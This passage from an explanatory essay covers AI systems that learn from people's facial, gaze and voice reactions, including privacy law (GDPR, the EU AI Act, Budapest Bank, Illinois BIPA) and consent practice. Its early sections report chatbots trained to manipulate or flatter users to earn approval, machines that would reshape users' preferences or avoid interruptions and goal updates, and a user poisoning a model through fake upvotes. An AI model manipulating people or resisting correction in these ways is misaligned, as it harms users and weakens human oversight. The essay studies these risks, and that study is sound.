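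The researchers also tried to prevent the manipulation with extra safety training and a second model that filtered out bad answers. Both helped in some settings and backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose how vulnerable to make them, so the experiment shows what the training rewards but gives little evidence of how often real users would be manipulated.

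A milder version of this problem occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The episode supports Agar's view that people can catch such problems while the machines are still fairly weak, but it also shows that a large company can release a model with such a problem despite running its own tests.

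People may well approve of answers that are bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot about personal conflicts. Those who talked to a flattering one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

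*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar pattern in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The researchers searched for conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but users rated conversations more highly when this risk was greater. Training on those ratings would therefore push the model toward riskier conversations.

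Smiles could be easier to exploit than ratings, because someone who clicks a button can stop and think first. But people alone with a machine often show very little on their faces, so the machine would have fewer reactions to learn from. Nobody has repeated the experiment of Williams and colleagues with facial expressions, so it isn't clear which effect is larger.

### Judging the future by today's values

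In 2012, Hibbard proposed a remedy for the flaw he had admitted. One system would watch people interact with many limited AI agents and build a model of each person, without acting in the world. A second system would act. To evaluate a possible future, it would let each simulated person explore that future and score it from 0 to 1. The reward in this design comes from answers to questions, and facial expressions no longer have a special role.

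The most important factor is whose values produce the score. Suppose a household robot can either serve its owner soup or first persuade her to love plain rice and then serve her that. She would score the soup at 0.6. She would score the rice at 0.2 today, but at 0.95 once persuaded.

| Whose values count | Soup | Persuasion, then rice | The robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's values in that future | 0.6 | 0.95 | Persuasion |
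| The owner's values today | 0.6 | 0.2 | Soup |

If outcomes are scored by a person's current values, the robot gains nothing by changing her taste. Hibbard also kept the list of people who count fixed, so that the system couldn't raise its score by creating new people who are easy to please.

The drawback is that the robot ignores changes she would welcome. If she dislikes opera today but would love it after a few visits, the visits score low by her present tastes. Hibbard wanted the system to update its model regularly, which would add her new tastes once she had acquired them. But Soares points out that a machine may have a reason to prevent such updates, because they would lead it to pursue something that scores poorly under its current goal.

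The method also needs extremely good simulations of people. If a simulated owner mistakenly gives a high score to a bizarre future, a powerful optimiser will tend to find that future, just as it would find the errors in a smile recogniser.

### Treating the smile as evidence

In 2019, Hibbard compared his paper with Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and described the two as very similar. Russell wants machines to be uncertain about what people prefer and to treat human behaviour as evidence of it. The EMPATHIC taxi did this on a small scale and received no reward for the faces themselves. Such a machine should have no incentive to paralyse anyone's facial muscles, since a forced smile gives it no information about what the person prefers.

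That is true only if the machine understands that the smile was forced. Return to A and B, and suppose researchers trained the reaction mapping on people's responses to A. Of the 50 people who smiled, 48 were satisfied, and so were 32 of the 50 who didn't. The mapping therefore reads a smile as a 96% chance of satisfaction and its absence as 64%. After B, it would estimate that

0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.64 = 93%

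of people are satisfied, when the true figure is 40%. A machine that trusts this estimate picks B, just like the machine that simply counts smiles.

The estimate improves if the machine accounts for how its own action affects faces. If action B makes 90% of people smile whether they are satisfied or not, a smile after B is no evidence of satisfaction, and the machine has to rely on its earlier estimate. But somebody has to measure this effect for each kind of action, and a machine that invents new actions will keep producing some whose effect nobody has measured.

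### Alarms and later questions

Reactions are less risky as alarms than as rewards. The coffee robot could stop and ask when someone grimaces, without earning anything for smiles. Designers would still have to keep the alarm out of the reward. If the robot loses points for every grimace, it can avoid the loss by working when nobody is looking or by hiding the broken cup. Even without a direct penalty, a robot that earns points for finished coffees earns fewer when alarms interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that some learning algorithms don't learn to avoid interruptions, so this problem may be manageable for simple agents.

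The robot could also ask people later whether they are satisfied, when the joke has worn off and they have seen the floor. If the difference is large, it needs few answers. If it asked 20 people after A and another 20 after B, about 16 and 8 of them, respectively, would be satisfied, and A would score higher more than 99% of the time. The robot could keep using reactions from day to day and use the answers to correct how it interprets the reactions.

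Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on chatbots in *RLHS*. Before evaluators gave feedback on a chatbot's advice, they saw a simulation of what would happen if the user followed it. Chatbots trained this way served users' interests substantially better than chatbots trained on immediate feedback. The evaluators' approval was explicit here too, but seeing the consequences first should help at least as much when the feedback is a smile, which comes sooner and with less thought than explicit approval.

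Asking people later doesn't reveal the third kind of manipulation, because someone whose wishes have changed will sincerely say she is satisfied. Researchers would need a record of what she wanted before she used the machine, or a comparison with similar people who never used it, to detect the change.

### People who fake their reactions

People can also manipulate the machine by smiling or wincing on purpose, though not always dishonestly. The museum visitors who exaggerated their expressions were probably trying to teach Mario more clearly.

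Exaggerating reactions becomes a problem when people want different things. Suppose three flatmates have a heating system that estimates each person's preferred temperature from their reactions and sets the average. They prefer 18, 20 and 25 degrees, so it chooses 21. If the third flatmate exaggerates her shivering and the system estimates her preference at 31 degrees, the average rises to 23, which is closer to what she wants. The other two then have a reason to exaggerate too, for example by fanning themselves.

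Using the middle value instead of the average removes this incentive to exaggerate. The system sets 20 degrees whether the third flatmate seems to want 25 or 31. It also sets 20 if she is ill and really needs 31, because limiting the effect of exaggeration also limits the effect of some sincere strong feelings.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found the same tension in systems trained on comparisons. With existing methods, one person who misreports their preferences can make the resulting policy serve the group badly. But methods that fully remove the incentive to misreport can produce policies much worse than the best possible one.

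A single user may be able to influence a chatbot that millions of others use. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model to give either a normal answer or one containing false information, then upvoted the false one. After further training on this feedback, the model was more likely to repeat the false information to people who had never seen the original prompt. Votes are easy to fake in large numbers, while facial expressions are harder to fake if a person has to sit in front of the camera. But where the recordings come from users' own devices, users could submit generated video instead.

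A household robot could compare people's reactions with their actions, which are usually harder to fake. If a child grimaces at every spoonful of soup but then asks for a second bowl, the request is the better guide to whether the child likes the soup.

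## Consent and the law: the EU ban on emotion recognition at work and the Budapest Bank fine

People can exaggerate or hide a reaction only if they know a machine is reading it. For more than three years, Budapest Bank in Hungary used software to estimate from recorded phone calls how dissatisfied its customers were, without their knowledge. In February 2022, Hungary's data protection authority, NAIH, fined the bank 250 million forints, or about €650,000. The law firm CMS still lists this as the country's highest fine under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

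### The Budapest Bank decision

The European Data Protection Board's summary of the case, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes how software went through all new recordings every night, searched for keywords and estimated each caller's emotional state. It also measured silences, interruptions, and the speed, volume and tone of speech, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). The software then produced a list of customers, sorted by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees picked people from the list and called them back to find out what was wrong. The callers' tone was implicit feedback about the bank's service, but the bank used it to decide whom to call, not to train a machine.

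The bank did not tell customers about the analysis or give them a way to object. It said that mentioning the software would have made the introduction to each call too long.

The bank's legal justification was "legitimate interests", a GDPR ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if the interests of the people affected don't outweigh its own. NAIH found that the bank hadn't properly weighed its interests against its customers'. The bank had identified a high risk to customers' rights in its own impact assessment, but hadn't put the planned safeguards into practice. It also argued that the system stored no identifiable data, although each call had a number that could be traced to the customer.

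The quality of the software also counted against the bank. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022) reports that NAIH considered the software poor at predicting emotions and thought such analysis justified only in rare situations, such as the treatment of some patients. The scientific doubts about reading emotion are therefore also a legal problem, because a company can hardly argue that its interest in finding unhappy customers outweighs their privacy if its software can't reliably find them.

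NAIH ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to continue the rest of the processing only if it complied with the GDPR. The bank had also used the software on its employees' voices to measure their performance. NAIH told it to limit this to what was necessary and to inform the employees.

According to Lewis Silkin, NAIH found that the software made automated decisions, even though employees chose whom to call. The firm questions this finding because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based solely on automated processing. The fine doesn't seem to depend on this point, since the EDPB summary doesn't list Article 22 among the infringements.

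### Biometric data and consent under the GDPR

Although the case is about people's voices, the summary doesn't list Article 9 either, which contains the GDPR's strict rules on sensitive data. The GDPR defines biometric data as measurements of the body or behaviour that allow someone to be identified, and treats them as sensitive only when the purpose is to identify a person uniquely. Article 9 therefore covers software that unlocks a phone by recognising its owner's face, but usually not software that measures whether the same face is smiling.

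A video of someone's smile is personal data, so a company needs a legal ground for using it. Consent is one, but it has to be freely given, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. In its *Guidelines 05/2020 on Consent*, the European Data Protection Board considers it unlikely that employees can consent freely, because they may fear what happens if they refuse. A company that films its staff would normally need another ground.

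Article 9 also covers information about health. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. A gaze recording that reveals a medical condition could therefore need explicit consent or another exception. How far this extends to recordings that nobody analyses for medical purposes is open to interpretation.

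### The AI Act's rules and dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR because it doesn't require that the data can identify someone. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from such data. The preamble's examples of emotions include anger, amusement and satisfaction, but it excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting an obvious smile, frown or raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

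Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They aren't binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority over interpretation, but they show how regulators are likely to interpret the ban. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives some of their examples. A call centre may not use webcams and voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but the ban doesn't cover tracking its customers' emotions. Software that infers emotions from written text is also outside the ban because it uses no biometric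 data. The guidelines interpret the exceptions narrowly. General monitoring of stress at work is not a medical use, and "safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft.

So the ban would not protect Budapest Bank's customers today, though it would protect the bank's employees if the software inferred their emotions. The customers could still rely on the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that a system the AI Act does not ban can still be unlawful under other legislation.

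Where emotion recognition is legal, Article 50(3) requires anyone who uses the system professionally to tell people about it, but telling them doesn't make a banned use legal. According to the European Commission, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Addleshaw Goddard explains that people must be told by the time they first encounter the system. McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations* adds that the duty covers analysis after the event, which would include recordings that a company processes overnight.

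The Act also classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. These requirements were due in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them, partly because the necessary technical standards were late, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains. The amended text, which is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the following dates:

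| Rule on emotion recognition | Applies from | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duty to inform people | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk requirements | 2 December 2027 | No |

A system already on the market when the high-risk requirements begin will have to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't obvious when a robot's continued learning from its owner's face would count as a significant change in design.

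The same amendment moved machinery, including many robots, out of the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. A robot's face-reading software should still be covered, because emotion recognition is on a separate list of high-risk uses.

### Four machines under EU law

The table applies the ban to four uses of people's reactions. The last column shows which conclusions follow fairly directly from the text and the guidelines, and which are still open.

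| Use | Banned? | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording paid operators' gaze to train a robot arm | No | Fairly settled, if nobody infers emotions from it |
| Turning employees' facial reactions into rewards without naming an emotion | Possibly | Open |
| A home robot that reads its owner's face | No | Settled for the owner, open for people who work in the home |
| A school tutoring robot that reads pupils' emotions | Yes | Settled for ordinary use, less clear for research |

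Eye tracking alone isn't emotion recognition. EPALE, the EU's online platform for adult education, lists eye tracking in online exams as a permitted use, as long as the software doesn't infer emotions. The same reasoning should allow a company to record its operators' gaze as in *GazeAct*. But the company would break the ban if it used the recordings to find out which operators were bored or frustrated. Checking whether they were too tired to control the arm safely would be different, since fatigue is a physical state.

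The definition also includes "intentions", and a network that predicts which object an operator is about to pick up arguably infers one. The ban mentions only emotions, so it wouldn't apply, but the duty to inform and the later high-risk requirements might. However, a court could decide that "intentions" refers to something closer to a state of mind than reaching for a cup.

The second case is the hardest. EMPATHIC's network output only probabilities for three possible rewards, but it could estimate them only because the face reflects how the person feels about the event. The AI Act's preamble counts satisfaction as an emotion, and NAIH, applying the GDPR rather than the AI Act, regarded a ranking of customers by likely dissatisfaction as an analysis of their emotional state. A company could argue that the probabilities describe the event and not the person, but calling the output "reward"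 probably won't help if its purpose is to measure how pleased people are.

An alarm that estimates only whether the robot has made an error has a better case for falling outside the ban, because it can work without estimating how anyone feels. The safety exception might also apply if the alarm stops a robot arm from hitting a worker, but not if it only prevents wasted coffee.

The ban does not cover home robots, because a private home is neither a school nor its owner's workplace. But the home is a workplace for a cleaner or carer, and the Commission's guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly, so the legal position is much less certain if the robot reads that person's face. The AI Act does not require the owner to warn visitors, because it exempts personal, non-professional use. The manufacturer may have to warn them if it runs the face-reading software itself, for example on its own servers.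 It also needs a legal ground under the GDPR for any recordings it receives.

A European school couldn't legally use the preschool tutoring robot today, because its reward depended partly on how positive the children's expressions were. Parents' permission would make no difference, because the ban has no exception for consent. However, the guidelines list emotion detection in an online language course as an example of a legal use. Software that is banned in the classroom could therefore be legal for a child to use at home, unless a school required it.

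A university might still be able to repeat the preschool study, because the AI Act doesn't apply to systems that exist solely for scientific research. The Act has a separate exemption for product development, but it doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. Whether a trial in a working classroom counts as pure research could depend on who runs it and what they plan to do with the robot.

### Illinois and other US states

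The United States has no general federal law on biometric data. The best-known state law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint, iris scan or "scan of hand or face geometry", it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. People can sue without proving harm beyond the violation itself, and can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since an amendment in 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as a single violation.

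Whether reading a smile requires such a release is disputed. Software such as OpenFace locates the corners of the eyes and mouth, which resembles a scan of face geometry, but it can do this without identifying anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the law covers only face data capable of identifying a person. That year, a federal court in Illinois allowed job applicants to continue a lawsuit alleging that HireVue's interview software scanned their faces. The law's list doesn't include gaze coordinates, but the close-up images an eye tracker uses to calculate them may show the iris in detail.

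Illinois's biometric privacy law, the best known in the United States, exempts financial institutions that are subject to federal privacy rules, so a bank there could probably do what Budapest Bank did without violating it. Judges have applied the same exemption to several private universities, including DePaul, because they provide student loans. Much of the academic research on facial reactions would therefore fall outside the law, and participants would have to rely on the universities' ethics boards.

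Texas also requires notice and consent before a company captures biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can sue. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion to settle one case. Colorado's biometric rules, in force since July 2025, extend to employees. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that companies infer from other data, which could include a condition estimated from someone's gaze.

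### What gaze reveals about people

A recording of gaze can identify someone even without a name or a picture. In *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR*, Lohr, Proulx and colleagues (2024) tested this on recordings of 9,202 people, similar in quality to those from consumer headsets. With data from both eyes and a long enough recording, their model wrongly rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users when set to accept one impostor in 50,000.

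In that test, the model only had to tell whether two recordings came from the same person. Finding one person among many is harder, and the researchers estimate that their model would be useless with 148,000 or more candidates. The *GazeAct* dataset has only 20, and its eye tracker took 300 samples a second, so someone who had another good recording of an operator might well find that operator in the dataset, even without names in the files. IFLLM's webcam data, with about ten imprecise samples a second, should be much harder to match.

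Deliberately degrading gaze data can make it harder to identify people from it. In *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Streaming Eye-Tracking Data* (2021), David-John and colleagues reduced the rate of correct identification from as much as 85% to as little as 30%. Software could still predict where people would look next with an error of less than 1.5 degrees. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, 1.5 degrees is about 1.6 centimetres on the screen, which is smaller than the average error of the webcam trackers that Belopolsky and Perdreau tested. This would be acceptable for finding out which paragraph someone is reading, but perhaps not for marking a rice cooker's button.

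Gaze can also reveal health conditions. Jones, Klaiman and colleagues (2023) showed videos of social situations to 475 children aged 16 to 30 months who were being assessed for autism. Their eye-tracking test identified 71% of the children whom experts diagnosed with autism and correctly ruled it out in 81% of the others. In *Screening for Dyslexia Using Eye Tracking during Reading* (2016), Nilsson Benfatto and colleagues classified 185 schoolchildren as having a high or low risk of dyslexia with about 96% accuracy, based on less than a minute of reading.

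The second result is especially relevant to chatbots that record how people read. But about half of these children were at high risk of dyslexia, because the researchers selected them that way. Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 users have dyslexia, and the software is right 96% of the time both for people who have it and for people who don't. It would flag 48 of the 50, along with 38 of the other 950, so 44% of the people it flagged wouldn't have dyslexia. A company that acted on these results would expose some people's condition and wrongly attribute it to nearly as many others.

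### How headset makers restrict access to gaze

Apple does not give ordinary apps on its Vision Pro headset access to where the user is looking. The operating system highlights the button the user looks at, and the app receives the user's choice only when the user taps two fingers together. These apps therefore cannot collect attention signals the way IFLLM did.

On Meta's Quest Pro, eye tracking was off by default, and an app needed the user's permission to use it. The headset processed the images of the eyes itself and gave the app only the direction of gaze. Google's Android XR also requires permission, and distinguishes between coarse and fine eye tracking. Users can refuse, but few will know that a game that tracks their gaze could also use the data to estimate whether they have dyslexia.

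Gaze data can leak even when apps have no direct access to it. In 2024, researchers demonstrated an attack called GAZEploit, which used the eye movements of a Vision Pro user's avatar during video calls to infer what the user was typing by looking at a virtual keyboard. From the avatar's eyes alone, they could identify the letters in messages within five guesses 92% of the time, and the letters in passwords 77% of the time. Apple then changed the software so that the avatar disappears while the keyboard is in use.

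### How the researchers asked for consent

The coffee robot stood in a hallway that anyone could walk through, so Stiber and colleagues had to warn people before they came close. The researchers taped a line around the robot and put up signs next to it and on the hallway doors. Stepping over the line meant agreeing to be recorded. A depth camera detected when someone crossed the line and started the other cameras, but the system didn't store the depth camera's video. Visitors then gave explicit consent on the touch screen before ordering, and the researchers kept recordings only of people who did.

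The procedure was careful, but the cameras started before the visitor had read the consent screen. The screen was also part of placing an order, which only one person in a group needed to do. The others' consent would have depended on the tape and the signs, unless somebody asked them separately. Participants sometimes talked to passers-by too. The researchers excluded these people and their speech from the analysis, but only after the microphone had picked them up.

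Cui and colleagues asked for consent but deliberately kept their explanation vague, because observers who knew that a network would learn from their faces might have started to put on expressions. They told the observers of the taxi game that their "reactions are being recorded for research purposes", gave no other details about how they would use the recordings, and explained the experiment at the end of the session.

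The chatbot readers in IFLLM knew more about the recording. An ethics board had approved Chang and colleagues' protocol, and new workers agreed to the data collection in a questionnaire before their first task. The website also showed them their own webcam image while they calibrated the eye tracker. It stored gaze coordinates but no video, so the dataset contains no faces. However, the dataset still links what people asked, how they read the answers and which answers they preferred.

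Leaving out the video of facial reactions loses information. The first two ERR@HRI competitions distributed only measurements extracted from the recordings. The third released the original webcam videos, in which the viewers are identifiable, because the organisers wanted teams to train networks directly on the images. Parreira and colleagues had each team sign a data use agreement that prohibited sharing the videos and required adequate security. The rules on the ERR@HRI website limit use of the videos to non-commercial purposes within the competition, admit only teams from academic and non-profit institutions, and require them to comply with the GDPR.

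The agreement gives the organisers someone to hold responsible, but they can't use it to recover a video that a team has copied or lost. Videos are also harder to anonymise than spreadsheets, because blurring a face beyond recognition may hide the wince. The neckband could partly solve this problem because researchers could share its facial measurements without the images, though some measurements may be characteristic of the wearer.

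### When an honest explanation changes the reaction

A company can't copy the EMPATHIC procedure for a product in daily use, because users who were told the purpose after the first session would already know it in the second. The GDPR also requires anyone who collects data directly from people to tell them the purpose at the time, with no exception for research. Its preamble does allow people to consent to a broad area of scientific research when the exact purpose isn't yet known. But Cui and colleagues knew their purpose and worked in Texas, so a European team that wanted to use the same wording would need good legal advice.

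How people react depends on what exactly they are told. Visitors to the coffee robot and observers of the taxi game knew about the cameras and still reacted, so knowing about the recording may leave most of the signal intact. But the museum visitors who believed that their faces would train the agent exaggerated their expressions. When people know that their reactions are used for teaching, part of the signal becomes explicit feedback.

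Exaggerated faces are easier to read, so this isn't necessarily bad for the machine, but people now have to make an effort to provide the information. Someone who feels watched at home could instead keep a straight face, which a robot would have trouble telling from contentment.

Asking for consent also changes who is in the data. People who dislike cameras can stay behind the taped line, so their reactions are missing from the hallway recordings. At least eight people or groups approached the coffee robot without completing an order. They may not have wanted coffee, but if some of them left because of the consent screen, the remaining visitors were probably more comfortable being filmed than the average person in the building.

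One compromise would be for a robot to keep the last minute of video in its own memory and then ask its owner whether it may learn from her reaction to, say, a broken cup. She could watch the clip first, so she would know exactly what she was agreeing to. The robot would still need a legal ground for filming her, and too many requests would be as tiresome as giving feedback by pressing buttons. Over time, she might also change how she reacts because she expects to be asked.

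None of this helps people who never see a consent screen, such as a guest at dinner or a child visiting a friend. A home robot could try to learn only from people who have agreed, but to recognise them it would have to compare every face in the room with its stored templates. In its *Guidelines 3/2019 on Processing of Personal Data through Video Devices*, the EDPB discusses the similar case of a hotel that uses face recognition to spot important guests who have consented, and concludes that the system is unlawful unless everyone else whose face it scans has consented too. Checking faces to protect guests' privacy could therefore bring the robot under the strict rules on identification, which usually don't apply to merely reading a smile.

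Choosing a different sensor avoids some of these problems. A headset's eye-tracking cameras point at the wearer's eyes and the neckband's cameras at the wearer's chin, so they mostly record only the person who agreed. But a microphone picks up everyone within earshot. The coffee robot's most reliable sign of trouble is a hand reaching in to help, and detecting it requires only a camera aimed at the work surface, where a bystander's face would rarely appear.
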